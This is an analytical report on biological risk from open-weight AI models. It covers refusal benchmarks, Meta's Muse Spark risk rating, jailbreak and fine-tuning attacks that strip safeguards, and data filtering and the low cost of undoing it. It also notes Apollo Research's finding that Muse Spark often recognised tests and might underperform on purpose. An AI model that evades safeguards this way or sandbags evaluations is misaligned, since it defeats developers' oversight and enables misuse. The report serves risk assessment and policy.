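SecureBio exists to reduce biological risks, and evidence that AI models are dangerous makes its work seem more necessary. BioTIER's funders included two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, and several AI companies, which helped to cover development costs. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the questions, the analysis or the writing.

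Reflection had the opposite incentive. It was about to publish Beam's weights and argued that the model added little to the existing risk, and high scores for DeepSeek and Qwen models would strengthen that argument. Its only reason to make those models' refusals look weak was that Beam's would look better by comparison.

Four organisations, including DeepSeek itself, have found that DeepSeek's models refuse few harmful requests. DeepSeek reported that unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of questions when tested with jailbreak prompts. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese institution, found that V3 refused only 12.8% of harmful biology requests without jailbreaks. SecureBio and CAISI reached similar conclusions with other methods. The capability results for 2026 have less independent support, because Reflection ran all the tests of the newest DeepSeek and Qwen models. However, SecureBio wrote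 the questions, and other researchers with access to them could repeat the tests on the same weights.

### How far open models lag in biology

SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, and CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind the frontier. Both figures describe general capability. The first covers open models from any country, while the second compares American with Chinese models.

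Two biology benchmarks in the Shanghai assessment gave conflicting results on whether open models lagged closed ones in mid-2025. On ProtocolQA, R1-0528 outscored all five closed models. On BioLP-Bench, the best open model, Alibaba's QwQ-32b, scored 21.6%, less than half of o4-mini's 45.1%. The comparison did not include the strongest closed models available, such as o3, so the true gap on BioLP-Bench may have been larger.

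The results for 2026 also vary by test. By November at the latest, Qwen 3.8 Max had matched GPT-5.5's April score in molecular biology, which implies a lag of no more than about seven months on routine laboratory questions. On World-Class Biology, Qwen was still ten points behind GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 was about five points behind, which suggests a longer lag in rare expert knowledge. But that test has only 96 questions, so the margin of error on each score is about ten points, and SecureBio and Reflection used different graders. The pathogen test changed between the two runs, so the gap of nearly five points on that test is hard to interpret.

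GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these comparisons show how long open models took to catch up with an older closed model, not the present gap. On the available evidence, open models lag by several months on written questions about common laboratory methods and probably by longer on the hardest questions. No study has measured the lag in practical help to novices. If the estimate for written questions is about right, a closed developer's refusals and filters keep a given level of biological knowledge from unmonitored users for months rather than years.

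## Muse Spark: a biology finding and weights withheld

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which *Introducing Muse Spark* describes as the first of a new family of models. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, but it offered Muse Spark only through its own assistant, Meta AI. Three weeks later, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* said the company's tests could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, might contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. Meta therefore rated the model "high risk" before safeguards. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Llama 4 had a published rating of that kind.

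### The rules Meta adopted the day before the launch

Meta rated Muse Spark under version 2 of its framework, dated 7 April and renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The table compares version 2 with version 1.1, which Meta would have used to judge Llama 4 if the framework applied to that model.

| | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is high risk if | it gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario | deploying it could substantially contribute to any threat scenario |
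| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Continue once safeguards have reduced the risk |
| Models covered | Those that "match or exceed", or only "exceed", the most advanced | Those likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones in a risk area, those that equal a model already found dangerous, and those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
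| Publication | "Relevant information" | A preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed |

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome. Several models can each be a material factor, so Meta can no longer excuse its model because a rival's is equally capable, as it could under the old phrase "uniquely enable". One part of the definition of critical risk still uses the old phrase.

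The response to a high risk rating looks more permissive than before, but little changes in practice, because under version 1.1 Meta could also try to reduce a model's risk to moderate and then release it.

Meta also changed the baseline, so an outcome now belongs in the framework if people could not achieve it with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. If novices could complete a dangerous task with existing downloadable models, but not with textbooks and the web, version 1.1 might have dropped that outcome as nothing new, while version 2 would keep it. However, Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have "existing AI models". Staff could therefore keep an outcome on the list but measure little uplift towards it because the control group had a rival's model. Meta does not explain how it reconciles the two baselines.

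Meta's list of key changes does not mention that version 2 replaced one of the novice scenarios. The version 1.1 scenario concerned small groups of novices who could consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, and its replacement concerns novices who increase the impact of an otherwise weak attack. The other novice scenario still covers "complex chemical or biological workflows", so laboratory work remains in scope, though less explicitly.

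### Scores on scientific tests

Meta gave Muse Spark several tests that it had also given Llama 4 Maverick, and repeated them for version 1.1 in July. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Human experts | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2.5 | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33 | 41.2 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
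| Virology Capabilities Test | 22 | 26.1 | 41.6 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31 | 44.9 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| WMDP-Bio | about 60 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79 | 64.7 | 79.5 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

The expert figures come from earlier studies that used the same tests, sometimes in slightly different versions. In April Meta counted only the ProtocolQA questions that a model answered, which probably raised scores on that test. Even so, Muse Spark scored more than twice as high as the experts in virology and well above them in molecular biology and on human pathogens. It led Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download, by two to nine points on most of these tests.

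Meta also tested the model on computing tasks, with access to software tools. On SecureBio's ABC Bench, it scored 96.8 out of 100 for designing DNA fragments and 92.3 for programming a laboratory robot. On a third task, which tests whether a model can get around the screening of DNA orders, it scored 54.1, and version 1.1 scored 63.2.

Muse Spark did less well on a harder set of five biological design tasks. Meta writes that it was on par with or above its peers on all but one task, but in the published scores it trails OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on all five, with an average of 46.2 against 58.5. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the April model's average is 39.2, perhaps because Meta changed the tasks or the scoring. Version 1.1 averaged 55.2, a gain of 9 or 16 points depending on which earlier average is right.

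### Tasks meant to match an attacker's obstacles

A model can answer biology questions well without helping anyone past the steps where attacks usually fail. Meta and the AI company Faculty therefore wrote 44 tasks about those steps: 15 on chemical threats, 16 on biological threats and 13 on practical matters such as planning and secrecy. Experts drew up a list of points for each task. Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

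The table shows how many tasks reached at least the lower mark. Meta did not name the three open-weight models it used for comparison, and it left out tasks that Model C refused.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open Model A | Open Model B | Open Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and execution | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

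Meta reports Muse Spark's biological result as 53% in its text, but its chart shows 8 of 16 tasks, or 50%. No whole number of tasks out of 16 gives 53%.

These tasks are closer to the real danger than a biology exam, but a score of half the points is hard to interpret. Meta acknowledges that experts disagreed about the tasks, the marking and the level of success that would help a real attacker. The experts also listed "critical failures" for each task, but Meta left these out of the published scores because the experts could not agree on how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt.

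Other choices may have made the model look weaker than it is. Meta ran the tasks on an isolated computer cluster without internet access or other tools, and it calls the results a lower bound. Meta used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, but that version retained some safety training and still refused often enough that Meta had to use a jailbreak.

Model A also graded every model's answers, including its own. A language model may favour answers written in its own style, so the near tie between Model A and Muse Spark is less certain than it looks. Meta had a separate group of consultants read some of Muse Spark's answers, and they agreed that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers. The chapter reports no uplift study, which would measure what people could do with the model that they could not do without it.

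If the scores are roughly right, Model A, which people could already download, was about as useful as Muse Spark on these biological tasks. By a marginal standard, publishing Muse Spark's weights would then have added little risk. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk anyway, because under version 2 the rating depends on whether the model itself could be a material factor.

### What "cannot rule out" establishes

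Meta words its finding in several ways that amount to different claims. It describes the model as "likely reaching" the high threshold in the abstract and says that it "meets" the threshold in the risk summary. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says only that it could not rule out a substantial contribution, which can be true of a model that is probably harmless.

It is also the claim that best fits Meta's method. Meta says its tests are designed to validate the absence of risk, which means they should rarely miss a dangerous model, even if they raise many false alarms. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a set of tests flags 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, the tests would flag 19 dangerous ones and 32 harmless ones. A flagged model would then have a 37% chance of being dangerous, and a model that passed would have a 2% chance.

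Tests like these give strong evidence of safety when a model passes but only weak evidence of danger when it fails. A failure can still justify caution, since a 37% chance of serious danger is far too high for a release that nobody can undo. The percentages are invented, and Meta has not estimated the real ones. The 44 tasks probably make Muse Spark's failure more informative than high scores on science questions alone would have been, but they don't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

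Meta kept the rating for version 1.1 on 9 July. It found somewhat higher capability and no new kind of biological risk. It reran the scientific tests but referred readers to the April report for the 44 tasks, so the July finding mostly continues the April one. Both ratings cover the outcomes in which attackers obtain known kinds of weapon. In April Meta suspected similar risks from new biological weapons but postponed a full assessment of them until a later form of release required one.

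Meta also reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform below its ability. Meta found changes in behaviour on 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities, so the finding is a reason to doubt the scores, though probably not a strong one.

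### Stronger models and a different burden of proof

Muse Spark outperformed Llama 4 Maverick on the biology tests that Meta gave to both, by 13 points in molecular biology, 24 in virology and 23 on ProtocolQA. Open Models B and C, the two weakest of the three open models Meta used for comparison, reached the lower mark on only about a quarter of the biological tasks, so a Llama model might have received a lower rating even under the 2026 tests. Meta could settle this by publishing Maverick's results on the same 44 tasks.

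Meta also changed its standard of evidence. In 2024 it found no significant uplift from Llama 3.1 and treated this as support for release. In 2026 it gave Muse Spark a high rating because it could not rule out a substantial contribution from the model. An inconclusive study would have led to release under the 2024 standard but to restrictions under the 2026 one.

The tests became stricter in most respects. For Muse Spark, Meta stated which version of the model it used, published scores and examined specific obstacles to an attack. The Llama 3.1 study was better in one respect, because it compared people who had the model with people who did not.

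Meta also had less to lose from a high rating in 2026, because it was keeping the model on its own servers and could still launch it with filters and monitoring. The same rating would have blocked an open release unless Meta found safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A developer that has already decided to publish weights therefore has a stronger reason to hope for a moderate rating, though this doesn't mean that Meta chose its findings to suit its plans.

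### Safeguards for a hosted model

Meta lowered Muse Spark's rating to "moderate or lower" by adding safeguards. It trained the model to refuse, added systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and began monitoring users' behaviour over longer periods. It published results for the refusals but kept most other details private.

The deployed assistant refused 98.0% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test. Meta used version 1 of the test, which has 501 requests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with SecureBio's later results for 52 models. When Meta added five standard jailbreaks to the same requests, the assistant refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of them. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta also offered to outside developers, refused 97.7% without jailbreaks and 96.8% with them.

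These jailbreaks did not adapt to the model's replies. In a separate test of general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. Meta says it plans to investigate adaptive attacks for chemistry and biology too.

Meta's requirement is much lower than these results. As an illustration, Meta says in the framework that a high-risk model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of BioTIER's requests, and at least 40% under "all adversarial attacks" in a typical set. On 501 requests, a model could pass while giving about 100 dangerous answers, or about 300 when someone uses a jailbreak. The 40% threshold is also ambiguous. If it is an average over five attacks, a model could pass by refusing half the requests under four of them and none under the fifth, which is the one an attacker would use.

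Refusal rates this low can still be useful on a hosted service, because the company sees the failed attempts. Suppose someone needs answers to ten dangerous questions and repeats each one until the model complies. If each attempt has the same independent chance of refusal, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Refusal rate | Requests needed for ten answers | Refusals along the way |
|---|---|---|
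| 92.6% (Meta AI's lowest result) | 135 | 125 |
| 80% (Meta's example without an attack) | 50 | 40 |
| 40% (Meta's example under attack) | 17 | 7 |
| Near 0% (a downloaded model after fine-tuning) | 10 | Almost none |

Forty refused requests about dangerous pathogens from one account should be easy to notice. A careful company might notice after seven, but it would have to act before the user got the remaining answers. The 40% standard therefore depends heavily on monitoring that Meta does not describe in detail. The actual number of refusals would probably be smaller, because real attempts are not independent and someone who finds a wording that works will reuse it.

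None of this protects a downloaded model, because nobody counts its refusals and fine-tuning can remove them, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. Meta measured the 98.0% on its complete assistant, including filters that need not accompany the weights, so the figure is weak evidence of how even an unmodified download would behave.

### What a high-risk model would need before open release

For open weights, Meta says it will also consider attackers who can change a model's behaviour through further training. It promises "domain-specific capability training" if it is considering publishing weights. Like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, this tries to find the most that a model could do after someone trained it for a dangerous field. The promise is an improvement on Meta's 2025 report on Code World Model, which left out such work.

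Meta did not do this training for Muse Spark because, according to its April report, it assumed users would have no access to the weights. That was reasonable for a closed product, but it means the April scores do not measure how dangerous an open Muse Spark would have been. The rating was already high without extra training, which would be more likely to raise it than lower it.

Under version 2, Meta could publish the weights of such a model in two ways. It could run further tests after capability training and show that the first rating was wrong because the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Or it could change the model so that its safeguards hold against a competent team with the weights and money for training. The second route is much harder, because known ways of protecting refusals do not withstand much hostile fine-tuning. Meta could also try to remove the dangerous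 knowledge, but it would then have to check whether an attacker could restore it.

Meta promises to update a preparedness report when a model moves from a closed service to an open release. This is useful because an open release changes the risk even if the weights stay the same.

### Did biology keep the weights closed?

Meta's documents support the conclusion that biology could have justified withholding the weights, but do not show that it was the reason. In its account of the launch decision and its chapter on chemistry and biology, Meta explains why it added safeguards, but does not say that it kept the weights closed because of what it found. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because it had planned a closed product. Early results might have influenced that plan, but Meta does not say so.

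Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, first spoke publicly about the model in an interview published on 13 May, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). The podcast's summary covers recruitment, pay and the effort to catch up with rivals, but mentions neither biology nor open weights. If Meta did withhold the weights for safety, chemistry and biology are the most likely reason, because they made up the only catastrophic risk area that Meta rated high in April. It rated hacking and loss of control moderate or lower.

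Meta also had commercial reasons to withhold the weights. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes Meta's plans for Muse, a personal agent with a paid subscription for heavy users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also hoped to take a small share of the transactions Muse carries out. Meta could earn less from these services if competitors could run the same model. In the same interview, Zuckerberg said that control of AI by a few laboratories worried him more than wide access, which fits poorly with the idea that safety alone kept Muse Spark closed. But these plans became public months after the April launch, and although they show a commercial motive, they don't establish that it decided the matter.

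European law gave Meta little reason to release open weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Constantin also reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights.

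### The open release in October

Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of a slightly older version, Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), under a licence that limits commercial use. Meta announced the release on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a change of direction.

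The timing fits both explanations for the earlier secrecy. Meta had given the model additional safety training, so it may have needed the time to make an open release acceptable. Meta had also launched a stronger closed model three days before, so it was no longer giving away its best product. *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents that closed model as one of Meta's two most capable.

Meta says it evaluated the open model for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds for release under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently a successor to the April framework. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement itself does not give the model's biology rating before safeguards or say whether Meta carried out the capability training it had promised in April.

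The rating before safeguards is the most important of these details. Version 1.1 was rated high risk in July, and version 1.2 is unlikely to contain much less biology knowledge unless Meta removed some. Meta must therefore have concluded that the earlier rating was too cautious, that its new safeguards would survive modification, or that different thresholds applied. The announcement mentions "strong safeguards", but strong refusals in the released version would not be enough to show that the safeguards would survive modification.

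The model has 816 billion parameters, but Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Its size alone will not confine it to well-funded laboratories, although training it further takes more computing power than running it. Unsloth already offers a converted copy for personal machines, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which is outside Meta's control. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning the model and training it with reinforcement learning.

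## Capabilities added after release

Muse Spark Open had fine-tuning tools the day it was released, and people can keep adapting an open-weight model for as long as they use it. A biology evaluation tests a model with the software, training data and companion models available at the time. All of these can improve later, even though the weights stay the same.

### How a search product changed what R1 could do

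Perplexity Deep Research is a harmless example. The search company Perplexity launched it soon after DeepSeek published R1, and it probably runs on a customised version of that model, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity uses Deepseek-R1 to offer Deep Research 10 times cheaper than OpenAI*. It carries out dozens of searches, reads the results and writes a report within minutes. OpenAI also tested it when assessing gpt-oss.

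Fortune (2025) reported that R1 alone scored roughly 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions on many subjects. Perplexity's product scored 20.5% according to The Decoder and 21.1% according to Data Phoenix. If the product runs on R1, Perplexity's additions more than doubled the score within weeks of R1's release.

Data Phoenix points out that Perplexity's product had internet access and R1 did not. The comparison is still the right one for a release decision, because anyone who downloads R1 can connect it to the internet, but it is not a fair comparison of the models themselves. The scores do not show how much of the gain came from searching, from Perplexity's changes to the model, or from the extra time spent on each question.

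Perplexity also trained R1 further so that it would discuss subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that this widened the range of answers without lowering the model's overall performance.

### Further training, more computation and other models

The gains in biology look smaller, at least in OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, where specialised training added little once the model had a browser.

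Training can matter more when the task is unfamiliar. OpenAI tested whether its models could operate AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time, while every other version and model tested, including the newer o1, scored zero. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and adds that such studies have often included little detail about their methods.

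Users can also use more computation on each question by letting the model reason longer or make several attempts. Casper and colleagues note that repeated rounds of reasoning, and fine-tuning on a few examples, have raised some models' abilities well above what was advertised. They add that these untapped capabilities are poorly understood in open-weight models. There is little evidence in biology beyond OpenAI's test of repeated answers from gpt-oss, which found no gain.

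There is even less evidence on combining models. In SecureBio's BioTIER study, other models answered few dangerous requests that DeepSeek-V3.1 had not answered, but the study did not measure how useful the answers were. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a user could get further by switching between strict and permissive models.

### Agents that operate biological design tools

Biological design tools are programs that predict how a protein or genome will behave, or propose new ones. Scientists use them to develop vaccines and drugs. Many have no simple interface, so a newcomer may struggle to choose the right tool, prepare the data and fix errors. A language model might do these tasks for them if it works as an agent, running code and acting over many steps. Lee and colleagues cite an index of more than 1,100 such tools released since 2019, so a model published today will have more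 of them to use next year.

The RAND team tested seven models from early 2026: four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three with open weights (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). They first wrote 61 questions about which tool suits which job. They asked each question with and without a list of 53 tools, and repeated everything three times.

Thirty-two of the questions described a function, such as generating a protein structure. With the list to choose from, six of the seven models answered more than 80% of these correctly, and a random guess would seldom be right. The other 29 questions described a project with some potential for harm, and many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop among the closed models. The open-weight models also did worse, though they seldom refused, perhaps because the questions were harder.

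The team then gave the agents two tools, EVEscape and ESM3. EVEscape estimates which changes to a viral protein could help the virus escape immunity, and the agents had to reproduce calculations from its published paper. The agents used ESM3, which designs proteins, to redesign either a harmless fluorescent protein or a surface protein of the influenza virus. Each agent made ten attempts at every version of a task.

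Most models that attempted the work could complete it, but not every time. They usually failed because of a single mistake, often in handling data, and Lee and colleagues think a person checking the work could have caught many of these mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly refused the tasks involving viruses or were blocked by their developers' filters. The open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models on the fluorescent protein task, but the task was too basic to separate strong models from very strong ones, so this result does not show that they are equally good at design.

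Nobody made the proteins or showed that they would work, and real design projects discard many candidates before and after laboratory testing. The study also had no human participants, so it could not measure uplift. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help the agents, and on the influenza protein they did worse with it. This makes it hard to predict how much more an expert would get from the same agent than a beginner would.

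The most useful finding for a developer deciding whether to publish weights is that the agents could work with unfamiliar software by reading its files and running its code. A developer can measure this general skill before release, and it will probably carry over to future tools, although the developer cannot measure how powerful those tools will be.

### Leaving the knowledge out: the Deep Ignorance experiment

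If a model can gain abilities after release, it may be better to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. The main proposal for doing this is to filter the pre-training text. OpenAI filtered some of gpt-oss's text without a clear effect, but a more thorough experiment in the same month had better results.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. They had another language model list the key terms in about 24,000 documents on sensitive areas of biology. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents, and removed about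 5% there.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio, but about as well on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer from the options alone, after finding that always picking the longest option would score 46% on the original test.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best methods that developers apply to a finished model. The attack ended after those 10,000 steps, so the figure is not an exact breaking point. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid a rival defence called circuit breaking. Filtering may therefore be especially good at preventing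 people who adapt a model for innocent purposes from restoring the knowledge by accident.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

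O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model's help. That is true of a fact stated in an abstract, but less so of a problem that requires finding and combining twenty papers. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field would search it less well than one that has it, as is the case with people. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

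### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps of training takes little computing on a model of this size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put one of the Deep Ignorance retraining runs at about ten hours on a single data-centre chip, or $50.

Suitable training text may cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a similar collection. This expense is probably a better argument for filtering than the cost of computing, but anyone who later obtains the first attacker's collection or retrained weights avoids it.

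Maiwald and colleagues tested the same defence on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, but they did about as well as before on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, because most of it is public.

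Undoing the filter took more computing for larger models. The largest had nearly five times as many parameters as the next largest and needed roughly three to six times as much computing. If the computing needed kept growing in proportion to size, it would cost about $8,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small models of a different kind, and $8,000 would still not deter a well-funded group.

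Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. These ratios measure how much knowledge the filter removed, and restoring it takes much less computing than they suggest. To recover that knowledge, the filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as a model that had gone through unlearning, a method of suppressing knowledge after the main training.

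In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with regular adjustments during pre-training that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to undo this, 20 times as much as the 0.1 million needed to undo filtering alone. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so by Maiwald and colleagues' conversion, the attack would need less than a minute on one chip. However, the attack only had to make the model match an unfiltered one at predicting medical text. When it ended, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the one that had only been filtered.

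*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another method, which confines knowledge of a sensitive topic to a separate part of the model. A developer could then remove that part before publishing the weights and offer the complete model only to trusted users.

These methods are promising, but none has yet made a published model expensive to retrain. Their effect depends on details that developers rarely disclose. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science. Filtering this broadly would also remove much of what makes a model useful to biologists.

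### What a developer can try before release

A developer can try every kind of addition before release, but only in the form available at the time.

| Addition | What the developer can test | What the test will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Fine-tuning on the best data it can collect | Better data and training methods |
| Search and scaffolding | A browser and current agent software | Later software and newly published research |
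| Design tools | Operating the tools that exist | More accurate or easier tools |
| Other models | Combinations with current open and closed models | Stronger partners released later |
| More computation per question | Several budgets, to see whether scores are still rising | Budgets that become affordable later |

*TamperBench* (2026) makes some of this work easier by collecting methods of modifying models in one toolkit, with standard measures of how harmful and how capable a model is afterwards. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights correlated with the success of separate attacks through prompts. Testing with known attacks can therefore help to predict whether a safeguard will fail against untried ones, but not what a future design tool will let the model do.

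### Safety margins and staged release

Developers can allow for what tests miss by keeping a safety margin, which means refusing to publish a model that scores just below the limit. Tse and colleagues' lower threshold for open-weight models has this effect. The right size for the margin is hard to choose. If DeepSeek had set a limit of 15% on Humanity's Last Exam, R1 would have scored six points below it, and Perplexity's product would have exceeded it within weeks.

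A developer should also not add up gains that it measured separately. Biology training might add five points to a plain model but almost nothing to one that can already look up the same facts. It is safer to test the strongest combination available and base the margin on how much similar combinations have improved in the past, though nobody has published a record of those improvements for biology.

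A staged release lets the developer start with a small group of users, watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans before the decision becomes final, as Z.AI did with security partners for GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to release a model partially. In one, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps some of its layers on a server. This slows the model down because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. In another, the developer publishes the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a leading language model has.

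A few months of limited access may show what skilled users can do with present tools, but it will not show what happens when a much better tool appears two years later. At some point the developer has to make the release decision without that information.

### Retesting, and what a bad result could change

Testers can repeat an evaluation whenever an important new tool or training method appears. Open weights make this easier in one respect, because the original file never changes. If the questions and grading also stay the same, any rise in scores beyond random variation must come from what the testers added. With a closed service, the developer may have changed the model or its filters between tests.

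The number of models is a bigger problem. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of modified versions are in circulation, and that fine-tuning each one before testing it would take a lot of computing power. Testers could focus on the most capable and most widely copied models, but no organisation has a clear duty to do or fund this testing.

Suppose that a retest in 2027 finds that a model published in 2025 can now help novices considerably. The developer cannot recall it, but the result could still change several things:

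- Hosting sites could remove the file and its modified versions.
- Companies that run the model for customers could withdraw it or add filters.
- The developer, and its competitors, could hold back similar models or stop using this one as a baseline for marginal risk.
- The makers of a design tool could restrict access to it, if the tool was responsible for the rise.
- Governments and companies that sell synthetic DNA could strengthen their own checks.

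Finding the modified versions takes some work. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone, so a site could recognise a modified version even if someone had renamed it. All these measures would work best if the retest came early, before many people knew what the model could do.

### Reasons to worry less

Most of the gains OpenAI measured in gpt-oss came from changes that are easy to test before release. If other models behave the same way, a thorough evaluation at release will already capture most of the capability that users can add later, and a modest safety margin may cover the rest. One developer's experiment on one model cannot establish this, and the RAND tasks involve a kind of addition that OpenAI did not test.

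Newer models also soon overtake older ones. By late 2026, Qwen 3.8 Max had overtaken gpt-oss-120b in molecular biology, so an attacker would have little reason to spend months improving the older model. This reduces the extra danger from any one release, provided that the newer model is available and the attacker can run it. But Qwen 3.8 Max's developer faced the same uncertainty about what capabilities others might add after release, and with a stronger model.

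Defences can improve after release too, and some work whichever model an attacker uses. EVEscape can help vaccine developers prepare for new variants, and DNA suppliers can update their screening. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers have already designed proteins that get past some screening methods, so suppliers would have to keep improving them.

Maiwald and colleagues found that their mid-sized protein model became proficient with a family of viruses mainly by training on that family. If the same holds for larger models, restricting access to newly collected data on the most dangerous pathogens could also limit what people can add to models that are already public, though existing public data would remain available.

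## What test scores say about laboratory work

Developers have based release decisions on written evidence, such as answers to biology questions or plans for an attack, but making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, three research teams published trials comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. AI helped a great deal with written tasks and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

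### Novices on written tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI condition could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others had ordinary web search.

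Access to AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and multiplying them by 4.16 raises accuracy from 5% to about 18%.

| Task set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
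|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| DNA fragment design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long-Form Virology, an expert-level design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

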